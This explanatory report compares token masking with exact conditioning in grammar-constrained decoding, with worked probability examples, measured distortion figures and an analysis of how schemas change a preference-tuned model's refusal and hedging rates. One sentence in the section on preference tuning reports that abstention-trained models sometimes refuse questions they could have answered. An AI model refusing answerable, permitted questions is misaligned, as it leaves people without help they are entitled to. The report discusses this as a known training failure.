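# Token masking and exact conditioning in grammar-constrained decoding of preference-tuned language models

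## What does it mean to constrain a language model to a grammar?

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model produce text in a fixed format. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, normally writes free prose. Much of the software built on such models needs stricter output, such as a database query that runs, a form with every field filled, or a date in a set order. The technique guarantees the format by removing, at each point in the text, every continuation that would break it. The model still supplies the probabilities of the remaining continuations, but the removal changes them, and some of them come from training in when to decline a request or admit ignorance.

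### Tokens and the probability of a string

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short runs of characters such as a word, part of a word, a bracket, or a few punctuation marks. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, describes generation as a cycle that begins when the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and a sampler picks one token according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle until the sampler picks a special end marker.

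These next-token probabilities also fix the probability of any complete output. It is their product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the prompt and all the tokens before it, and the final xₙ is the end marker. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, "green" has probability 0.10 as the first token, and the end marker has probability 0.50 after "green". The one-word answer "green" then has probability 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The other half of the replies that start with "green" are longer.

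The same text can split into tokens in several ways. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which could be one token, three single-bracket tokens, or a two-bracket token and a single-bracket token. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits.

### What a grammar and a schema specify

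A grammar is a set of formal rules that defines which complete strings are allowed. It has a start symbol, placeholder symbols, rules for replacing each placeholder, and the literal text that the replacements end in. The *Structured Outputs* documentation for vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, includes a toy grammar for database queries. Its only sentence pattern is SELECT a column, from a table, where a column equals a number. Each of the four slots has two possible fillers, so the grammar allows exactly sixteen strings. The accompanying sample request is for the username and email from a table of users. A model constrained to this grammar will still return one of the sixteen strings, even though none of them contains those names.

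Most developers write a JSON schema instead. JSON is a text format for data, with named fields inside braces, and a schema describes which fields a piece of JSON must have and what they may contain. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains the usual keywords: "type" sets the kind of value, "properties" lists the fields, "required" lists those that must appear, and setting "additionalProperties" to false rules out any others. The keyword "enum" limits a field to a fixed list of values. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a schema can also set the length of a list or a pattern that a string must match.

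The example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* extracts details from a sales email. Its schema requires three strings (a name, an email address and a plan of interest) and a field called "demo_requested" that must be true or false. The software compiles a schema like this into a grammar before generation starts, so this report treats a schema as a grammar in another notation. A valid output is any complete string that the grammar allows.

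### One masked step

At each step, an incremental parser determines which tokens could still lead to a valid output by reading the text as it grows and tracking its position in the grammar. A token is permitted if and only if at least one completion of the resulting text satisfies the grammar, as Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*.

Deciding which tokens to permit is complicated because a model's tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar of two units. B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, and C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. Valid strings alternate between B and C, starting with B and ending with C. The model's vocabulary has six tokens: "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ac" and "aba". At the start, the parser must permit "a" and "ab", which begin a B, and "aba", which completes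 a B and begins the next unit. It must reject "b", "c" and "ac". After "aba", the only permitted token is "c", because a "b" would make a second B in a row.

Token masking sets the probability of every token the parser rejects to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In practice, the engine sets the rejected tokens' logits to minus infinity, which softmax turns into probabilities of zero.

The software company Red Hat explains the method with the example of a developer who wants a model to answer only "red", "blue" or "green". Without the constraint, the model might reply, "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." The table shows the first step for an invented vocabulary of six tokens, with invented probabilities.

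| Token | Raw probability | Mask | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| While | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| blue | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 |
| red | 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 |

Three tokens survive, with 0.20 between them, and dividing each by 0.20 brings the total back to 1. "Green" was two and a half times as probable as "red" before the mask and still is. The 0.80 that belonged to longer replies has gone, and with it the remark about not seeing colour. Written generally, with m(t) equal to 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the masked probability q of a token t after a given prefix is

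q(t | prefix) = P(t | prefix) × m(t) ÷ Σ P(v | prefix) × m(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

At the second step, the grammar permits only the end marker. After "green", masking raises the end marker's probability from 0.50 in the earlier example to 1. Masking also raises it to 1 after "blue" or "red", whatever probability the model gave to stopping there. Park and colleagues call constrained decoding greedy because the parser checks only that a valid completion exists, and the completion's probability under the model does not affect the mask.

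The guarantee can fail in practice. An output can hit a length limit before the last brace closes. In a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Ted Sanders of OpenAI says a confused model can keep printing technically valid text without ever closing the object. Engines also differ in how faithfully they translate a schema. Geng and colleagues found that the best of six frameworks supported twice as many real-world schemas as the worst, and Park and colleagues found existing tools that masked tokens they should have kept. Such masking makes the enforced grammar narrower than the one the developer wrote and excludes valid outputs without any error message.

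### Asking, masking and discarding

Masking is one of three ways to get a model to produce a given format. The simplest is to ask for the format in the prompt and rely on the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, on the company's own test of complex schemas, a model trained for the purpose matched the schema 93% of the time and an older one less than 40%. With masking added, the newer model reached 100%. Current models probably do better without masking, but even a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean a thousand failures a day in a pipeline that handles a million daily requests.

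Another way is to let the model write freely, check each complete output against the grammar, and discard the ones that fail. The remaining outputs appear in the same proportions as they would from the unconstrained model, which is called exact conditioning. The drawback is that this can take many attempts. If the valid mass, the total probability the model gives to valid outputs, is 0.93, the software needs slightly more than one attempt on average, but if it is 0.001, the software needs a thousand. The retry loops common in practice work differently. Modular's *Structured outputs* describes one that sends the failed output back with an explanation of what went wrong, which changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities of everything that follows.

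Deployed systems usually describe the required format in the prompt and also enforce it with a token mask. Anthropic adds a system prompt describing the expected format whenever a developer turns on structured outputs, and vLLM advises developers to describe the schema in the prompt because results usually improve. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the effects of the prompt and the mask hard to separate. When a model that would have declined in prose fills in a form instead, the prompt alone may explain the change.

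### Where masking is in use

In 2023 *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that the technique did not work with hosted services such as OpenAI's, because outsiders had no access to the full next-token distribution. Vendors have since built it into their services, starting with OpenAI in August 2024. Anthropic released a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). The feature now covers Anthropic's current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Google offers schema-following for Gemini, described in *Structured outputs*, and Geng and colleagues include it among the constrained decoding systems they tested. Developers who run open models themselves can choose among several engines, such as vLLM, which accepts a list of choices, a text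 pattern, a JSON schema or a full grammar.

Tool calls are the other large use. A tool call is structured text that a model outputs to have the surrounding software run a function, such as a flight search. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without masking, the model might supply the word "two" instead of 2, and the function would fail.

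Masking does well on the measures its developers care about. Geng and colleagues report that it can speed up generation by half, since the engine can fill in forced text without running the model, and that it raised accuracy on their downstream tasks by up to 4%. Those tasks test whether the model answers correctly, but not whether it still declines when it should.

### What preference tuning makes more probable

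A newly pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then train it further on judgments of its outputs. Often, people or another AI model compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict those marks, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation adjusts the original model to make replies with a high predicted reward more probable. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the marked pairs without a reward model. Both methods produce a tuned model by changing the same next-token probabilities that masking later edits.

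Tuning makes refusals and hedges more probable. A refusal is an output that declines the request, and a hedge is all or part of an output that states uncertainty or missing evidence. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats both as forms of abstention, on a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to a reply that disclaims knowledge and then guesses.

Some training methods teach models directly to abstain. In one that Wen and colleagues review, researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained on the result. Another used a reward function that ranked abstaining above answering incorrectly. Models tuned on such data sometimes refuse questions they could have answered. Preference optimisation can reduce these mistaken refusals, or cause more of them if the reward puts too much weight on safety. A tuned model's refusal rate therefore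 depends on how it was trained.

Most formats leave little room for a refusal or a hedge. A refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" cannot begin a JSON object, so the mask removes it at the first token, unless the vendor lets refusals bypass the schema, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for unsafe requests. A hedge can still fit in a free-text field but not in an enum, as Usman (2026) observes in *PhantomFill*, a study of how models fill in forms when the evidence is missing. As a remedy, Usman tests adding an escape value to the schema, such as "insufficient_evidence" or null, so that the model can decline to fill a field. One of OpenAI's sample schemas, which extracts tasks from meeting notes, allows null for the due date and the owner if the notes don't specify them. Anthropic's sales-email schema has no escape values, so "demo_requested" comes back true or false even for an email that never mentions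 a demo.

A refusal or hedge can therefore go missing for three reasons: the prompt asked for a filled-in form and the tuned model complied, the grammar contained no string that declines, or the grammar contained one but masking gave it a smaller share of the probability among valid outputs than the tuned model would have. This misweighting is the hardest to notice, because every output still fits the schema and the escape value is still available. In the colour example, masking preserved the ratio of "green" to "red" at the first step, then overrode the model's probability of stopping at the second. A real JSON object takes dozens or hundreds of such steps, which raises the question of whether the probabilities learned in tuning are preserved across them.

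## How does token masking differ from exact conditioning?

Token masking and exact conditioning produce the same set of strings, but often with different probabilities. Only exact conditioning always preserves the strings' relative probabilities under the model, because it divides the probability of every grammatical string by the same number, their total probability. Token masking divides at each step by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which can differ between prefixes.

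### One division or many

Let Z be the valid mass, the model's total probability for valid outputs. Under exact conditioning, a valid string w has the probability

P(w | valid) = P(w) ÷ Z

and an invalid string has none. Z is the same for every string, so a valid output that is twice as probable as another under the model stays twice as probable. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, a forerunner of the 2025 paper on parsing, take this distribution as the target and measure masking against it.

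Masking divides at every step instead. Let a₁ be the allowed mass at the first step, meaning the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the parser permits there, and let a₂, a₃ and so on be the same quantity at later steps. In the colour example a₁ was 0.20. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities along a string gives

q(w) = [P(x₁) ÷ a₁] × [P(x₂ | x₁) ÷ a₂] × … × [P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ÷ aₙ] = P(w) ÷ (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

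The numerator is again P(w), but the divisor now depends on the path that the string takes through the grammar. (Strictly, the formula holds for a sequence of tokens. A string that splits into tokens in several ways gets the sum over the splits that the parser permits.)

The colour example shows the difference if we add stopping probabilities for the other two answers. The end marker had probability 0.50 after "green". Suppose it has probability 0.25 after "blue" and 0.875 after "red".

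| Answer | Model's probability P(w) | Product of allowed masses | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| blue | 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015 | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| red | 0.04 × 0.875 = 0.035 | 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The valid mass, Z, is 0.050 + 0.015 + 0.035 = 0.100. The model gives "red" more than twice the probability of "blue" as a complete answer, yet masking produces "blue" more often. Masking multiplies a string's probability under exact conditioning by Z ÷ (a₁ × … × aₙ), so a string becomes too likely if the product of its allowed masses is smaller than Z and too unlikely if it is larger. "Green" keeps its correct probability because its product equals Z.

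Under token masking, the probabilities of the valid strings add up to 1 only if generation always finishes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of endless opening braces. Any probability of such endless runs is missing from the valid strings' total.

### Forced steps cost nothing

At the second step of the colour example, the grammar permits only the end marker, to which the model gives probability 0.25 after "blue". This 0.25 is a factor of both P(w) and the product of allowed masses, so it cancels. Under masking, an improbable token therefore doesn't lower a string's probability if the grammar forces it. Exact conditioning keeps the full factor of 0.25 in the numerator.

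Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* with a model that writes AA, AB, BA and BB with equal probability and a constraint that rules out AA. Exact conditioning gives each of the other three outputs a probability of 1/3. Masking gives AB a probability of 1/2, because an output that starts with A can continue only with B, and gives BA and BB 1/4 each. If the model's probability of writing B after A drops to 0.0001, masking still produces AB half of the time, whereas exact conditioning would produce it about once in ten thousand outputs.

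A schema forces much of the punctuation in a JSON object and the name of every required field, so these cancellations are common. Engines that fill in forced text without running the model never compute the probabilities that cancel.

Researchers who built taggers and parsers called this effect label bias, and *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) cites descriptions of it going back to 1991. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) explains that a model that rescales its probabilities to sum to 1 at every step favours actions that leave it fewer choices later. Those earlier models learned with the rescaling in place, whereas a language model learns over its whole vocabulary and the mask introduces the bias during decoding. Samplers that cut off improbable tokens can also use either a local or a global divisor, and *Local and Global Decoding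 in Text Generation* (2024) defines both.

### The five-bit grammar

Park and colleagues illustrate the distortion with a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and every five-bit string that starts with 1, for a total of 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the example to a model that always writes five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability each time. Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32, and the valid strings have a total probability of 17/32. Exact conditioning therefore gives each valid string a probability of (1/32) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17, or about 6%.

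Under masking, both bits are permissible at the first step, so the allowed mass is 1. After a 0, the grammar permits only another 0 at each of the four remaining steps, and the allowed mass is 1/2 each time. The product of the allowed masses is 1/16, so 00000 receives (1/32) ÷ (1/16) = 1/2. After a 1, both bits remain permissible at every step, so the product is 1 and each string keeps its original probability of 1/32. Exact conditioning would give each of the seventeen permitted strings a probability of 1/17, so masking makes 00000 eight and a half times as likely as it should be.

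Total variation distance is a common measure of such a gap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

Park and colleagues also tested the grammar with a real prompt, which asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open tuned model, produced one around 90% of the time. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. They attribute the drop to the first bit, where the model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability. About half of the masked outputs therefore started with 0, and the grammar then allowed only 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

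That explanation seems incomplete. If half of the outputs were 00000, only about 60% of the others ended in 1, since the overall rate was 30%. This is probably because the grammar cuts every string off at five bits. After 10110, the unconstrained model would probably continue until it wrote a final 1, but the mask permits only the end marker and raises its probability to 1. Exact conditioning would rarely return 10110, since the model rarely stops after a 0. Both losses come from forced steps, one of them at the end of the string.

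The example is unfavourable to masking because the prompt left out the length limit and the rest of the grammar, whereas most deployed systems describe the format they enforce. It still shows that masking can make a model break an instruction that it follows well on its own, even though many valid outputs would have satisfied that instruction.

### The exact next-token rule

A decoder generates tokens from left to right, so to sample from the exact distribution it needs that distribution's next-token probabilities. These depend on the future validity of a prefix, Φ(prefix), which is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from that prefix, ends in a valid output. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality.

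The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Among valid outputs that start with a given prefix, the share that continue with token v is one total divided by another:

- The valid strings that start with the prefix and then v have a total probability of P(prefix) × P(v | prefix) × Φ(prefix + v).
- All the valid strings that start with the prefix have a total probability of P(prefix) × Φ(prefix).

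P(prefix) cancels, which leaves

P(v | prefix, valid) = P(v | prefix) × Φ(prefix + v) ÷ Φ(prefix)

The future validity of a prefix, Φ(prefix), is the sum of P(v | prefix) × Φ(prefix + v) over all tokens v. A decoder should therefore multiply each token's model probability by its future validity, Φ(prefix + v), and rescale the results to sum to 1. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the same rule in *Attention Meets Reachability* and identify it as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory for conditioning a random process on how it ends.

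Multiplying the rule's per-token probabilities along a whole string gives the model's original probability for that string divided by Z, the valid mass. The future validity in each step's numerator cancels with the one in the next step's denominator, leaving only the future validity of the finished string, which is 1, divided by that of the empty prefix, which is Z.

Masking follows the same rule as exact conditioning but rounds every future validity above zero up to 1. In the five-bit grammar with the uniform model, the future validity is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each by the model's 1/2 and rescaling gives 1/17 and 16/17, whereas masking gives each first bit a probability of 1/2. After that bit, masking matches exact conditioning. For the prompted case, Park and colleagues sketch a model that gives a first 0 a probability of 0.45 but stops after five zeros with a probability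 of only 10⁻⁸. The whole string then has a probability of 0.45⁵ × 10⁻⁸, about two in ten billion, but masking still leaves the probability of the first 0 at 0.45. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) attributes the same failure to the fact that locally constrained decoders typically use only the text so far and a single token of lookahead.

The parser can supply the rounded value used in token masking with little computation because it depends only on the grammar. The true value used in exact conditioning depends on the model's probabilities for every valid continuation, and *GrammarRL* (September 2026) still describes computing the exact distribution as generally impractical.

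### When the two agree

Masking gives the correct next-token probabilities if and only if all permitted tokens have the same future validity. Alpay and Senturk prove this, as do Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. It holds because a factor that is the same for every permitted token cancels in the rescaling. The distributions over whole strings agree only if the condition holds at every prefix the decoder can reach.

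Masking is exact at a step if every permitted token has the same probability of leading to a valid output, even if that probability is only one in a thousand. A forced step meets this condition because it has only one permitted token. The error it causes occurs earlier, at the branch that leads to it.

The valid mass Z limits the total error. Masking divides by the allowed mass at each step, which never exceeds 1, so it never gives a valid string less than its original probability P(w). Exact conditioning gives the string P(w) ÷ Z. Summed over all valid strings, the shortfalls under masking are therefore at most 1 − Z, which also bounds the total variation distance. If a model already puts 0.93 of its probability on valid outputs, masking misplaces at most 7% of the probability. If the valid mass is 0.001, the bound is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. A prompt that describes the format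 well lowers the bound, but it also changes the model's probabilities for the valid outputs.

The gap between token masking and exact conditioning depends on which strings are forbidden as well as how many. Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each of them A, B or C with equal probability. They measured the gap as a KL divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal. Forbidding AAA and CCC produced a divergence of 0.016, while forbidding AAA and AAC, which share their first two letters, produced 0.043. Forbidding eight of the nine strings that start with A raised it to 0.38, because every output that started with A had to become the one such string still allowed.

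Nie and colleagues express the divergence at a single step in terms of future validity. The ratio of a token's exact probability to its masked probability is Φ(prefix + v) ÷ Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the average future validity of the permitted tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

KL(exact ‖ masked) = average of log(Φ(prefix + v) ÷ Φ̄), with v drawn from the exact distribution

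In the colour example, the three first tokens have future validities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.875, and Φ̄ is 0.50. The divergence is 0.50 × log 1 + 0.15 × log 0.5 + 0.35 × log 1.75, or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. The divergence over a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each step, each averaged over the prefixes that exact conditioning reaches. The total can therefore be large for long outputs with many uneven branches, even when the divergence at each step is small.

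Alpay and Senturk also give a bound that requires less information. The divergence in the opposite direction, from masked to exact, is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest future validities. This bound can be loose. In one of their examples, the valid strings are "a" and "ba", and the first token "b" has a probability of 0.4 under masking and 0.0625 under exact conditioning. The future validities differ by a factor of ten, so the bound is 2.3, while the actual divergence is about 0.47. The bound they derive from it on total variation distance is above 1 here, so it doesn't restrict that distance.

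### Measured gaps

Measuring the distortion directly requires a grammar small enough for researchers to compute the exact distribution. Nie and colleagues used balanced brackets with at most three levels of nesting and sixteen characters, which allows 988 strings. They also used a set of small JSON languages, each with a fixed list of valid objects. They report several figures for each kind of grammar, and these figures are not interchangeable.

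| Valid outputs | Model | How the figure arose | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 samples at temperature 1 | 0.996 |
| Balanced brackets | Qwen3-8B | Calculation over all 988 strings | 0.99995 |
| Balanced brackets | Toy language model | 10,000 samples | 0.418 |
| Five JSON languages, 3 to 2,000 strings | Qwen3-8B | Exact calculation | 0.174 to 0.681 |
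| Four of those, 3 to 24 strings | Character-level toy model | 5,000 samples | 0.247 to 0.843 |

The figure of 0.996 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, is close to the maximum, but it comes from an unusual case. The model's valid mass was only about one in ten million. In the later calculation, exact conditioning put more than 99.99% of its probability on the empty string, which counts as balanced. The masked decoder wrote brackets, so a developer who wanted brackets would prefer its output. The result shows that the two distributions can have almost no overlap, but it is poor evidence of the usual size of the gap. It also shows that the exact distribution is only as useful as the model's own preferences among valid strings.

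The toy model's distance of 0.418 is easier to interpret because its exact distribution is spread over more strings. Masking produced deeper and longer bracket strings than exact conditioning, with an average nesting depth of 1.72 instead of 1.09 and an average length of 5.85 characters instead of 2.77. The model favoured opening brackets, and masking allowed them without reducing their weight, even though each one made a valid ending less probable. Across ten random versions of the toy model, the distance averaged 0.32.

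The JSON results for Qwen3-8B come closest to ordinary use. Nie and colleagues queried the model at every possible prefix to compute both distributions without sampling error. In a language with three valid objects, each reporting a status, masking returned "error" 27% of the time and exact conditioning about 8%. In a language with four objects, one of two types had 1.7% of the probability under exact conditioning and 43.8% under masking. In another, the most probable object changed from a request for a metrics page to a request for a different page. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Across three prompt wordings for each of four languages, the distance between the two distributions averaged 0.405 and never fell below 0.119.

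These languages are narrower than most production schemas. Each allows only one way to write an object, with no optional spaces and no free text, and the model may put much of its probability on spellings that a real schema would accept but these languages exclude. Nie and colleagues limit their claims to grammars they can enumerate and report no exact distance for open schemas. A gap of several tenths is therefore well established for one model on small fixed lists, but the gap for a long form with free-text fields is unknown.

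The product formula itself has stronger support. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, across four model families, the outputs of masked decoders stayed within a total variation distance of 0.007 of what the formula predicts. The decoders used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This speeds up generation without changing the masked distribution.

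### Two meanings of "greedy"

Papers on this subject often call masking "greedy", which is easy to confuse with greedy decoding. Melcer and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, use the word for a decoder that checks only whether a token is permissible. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) warns that masking can "greedily sample its way into low-probability sequences", which makes sense only if the decoder still chooses tokens at random. Greedy decoding, in the more common sense, involves no randomness and always takes the most probable token. Developers get it by setting the temperature to 0. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* notes that a grammar mask works with any decoding method, including greedy decoding, random sampling from the top few tokens, and beam search, which keeps several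 candidate texts at once.

Masking preserves the order of the permitted tokens at each step, but always taking the top one can still produce a string far less probable than the best valid one. The most probable valid string is the natural goal for a decoder that doesn't sample, and *DINGO* (2025), a paper on constraining diffusion language models, defines an optimal constrained decoder as one that finds it. Suppose a model starts a five-bit string with 0 with probability 0.55 and with 1 with probability 0.45. After a 0 it writes another 0 with probability 0.1, and after a 1 it writes another 1 with probability 0.8. Greedy decoding picks 0 and must then output 00000, because the five-bit grammar allows no other string that starts with 0. That string has probability 0.55 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000055. The most probable valid string is 11111, at 0.45 × 0.8⁴ = 0.18, which is more than three thousand times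 as probable.

Knowing the future validity would fix this case but not every case. Suppose that 00000 has probability 0.05 and each of the sixteen strings that start with 1 has probability 0.04. Under the exact rule, the first token is 1 with weight 0.64 and 0 with weight 0.05, before rescaling, so taking the top token leads to a string with probability 0.04 and misses the best one. Exact next-token probabilities are the right ones for sampling, but finding the most probable string requires a search. When the unconstrained model's greedy output is already valid, masking returns the same text because the top token is allowed at every step.

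## In what sense does exact conditioning preserve preference tuning?

Exact conditioning preserves a tuned model's relative odds between any two valid outputs. Under an idealised account of tuning, it also produces the distribution that scores best on the tuning objective when only valid outputs are allowed. Real training departs from that account, and even in the ideal case, a model can decline requests far less often under a grammar than in prose.

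### The tuning objective and its optimum

Tuning by reinforcement learning starts from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and a reward r(w), which scores each output w. Maximising the average reward alone would go wrong. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let P₀ be the reference model's distribution over outputs for a given prompt, and Q any candidate distribution. The objective is

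J(Q) = average of r(w) − β × KL(Q ‖ P₀), with w drawn from Q

The positive number β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given distance from P₀.

To find the best Q, define a new distribution

P\*(w) = P₀(w) × exp(r(w) ÷ β) ÷ C

where C is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(w) = β × log(C × P\*(w) ÷ P₀(w)). Putting that into the objective cancels P₀ and leaves

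J(Q) = β × log C − β × KL(Q ‖ P\*)

The first term is the same for every Q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P\*, so P\* is the unique optimum. Any other model falls short of the best score by β × KL(Q ‖ P\*). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses this identity to build a training method, and lists direct preference optimisation among the methods derived from related identities.

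According to the formula, ideal tuning multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With β equal to 1, a reward advantage of 1.79 multiplies an output's odds against the other by about six.

### The same objective with only valid outputs

Now suppose that Q may put probability only on valid outputs. The expression for J(Q) still holds, so the best permitted Q is the one with the smallest divergence from P\*. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, solve this problem for any model P. For a valid output, P(w) = Z × P(w | valid), where Z is the valid mass, so

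log(Q(w) ÷ P(w)) = log(Q(w) ÷ P(w | valid)) − log Z

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from Q gives

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P conditioned on validity) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every Q, and the other term is zero only if Q is the exact conditional distribution. Exact conditioning therefore makes the smallest change to the model, measured by this divergence, that guarantees a valid output. If the model is the ideal P\*, the conditional distribution is also the best distribution over valid outputs under the tuning objective. It gives each valid output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(w) ÷ β).

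The masked distribution is one possible Q, as long as generation always finishes, so its divergence from the exact distribution adds to the unavoidable −log Z. In the colour example from the previous sections, the valid mass was 0.100, so −log Z is 2.30. The divergence from the masked distribution to the exact one is 0.10, for a total of 2.40. If that model were the ideal P\*, requiring one of the three words would lower the tuning objective by 2.30 × β, and masking would lower it by a further 0.10 × β, so most of the loss here comes from the format.

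Whether exact conditioning changes the model less than masking depends on how change is measured. By total variation distance, the two are equally close to the unconstrained model. Neither lowers the probability of any valid output, so each removes only the 1 − Z of probability on invalid outputs, and both distances equal 1 − Z. The argument for exact conditioning therefore depends on using KL divergence. The tuning objective uses the same divergence in the same direction, so this choice isn't arbitrary, but someone who cares about a different measure has less reason to prefer exact conditioning.

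### Tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for P\* as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(w) ÷ β) as the evidence. In their appendix, they set β to 1 and assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(w)) can be a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. Ideal tuning then conditions the reference model on the text being inoffensive. *SuperHF* (2023), *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adopt the same reading. Junxin Fan's *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as a generalised Bayesian update.

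On this reading, a grammar adds one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. Korbak and colleagues discuss such a case, a dialogue system that must never curse. Outputs with curses get zero probability, and all others keep their original probabilities up to rescaling. Each Bayesian update multiplies the probabilities by a likelihood and rescales them, so the order of updates doesn't matter. Conditioning the reference model on validity and then tuning it ideally, with the same reward and β, gives the same distribution as tuning first and conditioning afterwards.

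Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of sampling from it. A schema with no escape value is a fault in the target, so even a perfect sampler will reproduce it. When a token mask misweights outputs, the failure is in the sampling, and it can happen even with a well-designed schema.

### Odds and refusal rates

Because exact conditioning preserves the relative odds of valid outputs, Kim and colleagues conclude that it doesn't distort the model's knowledge or reasoning over those outputs. But a refusal rate is a share of all outputs, including those the grammar excludes.

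Suppose a model must decide on a refund when the receipt is missing. The table uses invented numbers and allows only three outputs.

| Output | Reference model | exp(r ÷ β) | Tuned model | Tuned model, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with "approve" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| JSON with "insufficient_evidence" | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prose pointing out the missing receipt | 0.30 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

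Tuning raised the odds of the escape value against approval from one in six to even, and exact conditioning keeps them even. However, the model's rate of declining falls from 80% to 50%. Conditioning redistributes the prose reply's 0.60 probability among the valid outputs in proportion to their probabilities, so half of it goes to "approve". The calculation uses only the probabilities of the strings, even though the prose reply and the escape value mean much the same thing. If the schema had no escape value, exact conditioning would approve every refund, and this would still be the best valid distribution under the tuning objective.

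Exact conditioning on a schema may itself make refusals much rarer than they are in prose, so a fall in refusals when a developer switches on a schema is not evidence that the mask distorts the model's distribution. Testing for distortion requires comparing the refusal rate under the mask with the rate under exact conditioning.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The result about the tuning objective assumes that training reached P\*. Junxin Fan's paper does not claim that training reaches P\*, and notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation as one approximate optimiser among others.

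There is some indirect evidence of the gap. For ideal optima, weakening the penalty increases both reward and distance from the reference model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty's strength and found that the trained models' reward scores didn't rise steadily with distance, which the paper attributes to training noise. Some developers may not use an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports an experiment in which training with the penalty brought no more true reward than stopping early without it, at the same distance from the reference model. A model trained without a penalty has no β, and so no P\* to compare it with.

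Developers can also change the reference model during training. Zhang and Zhang found that periodically replacing it with the current model raised their method's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.96 to 46.58. The argument still holds in the ideal case, because T exact rounds with penalty β give the same result as one round with the weaker penalty β ÷ T, so the optimum keeps its form.

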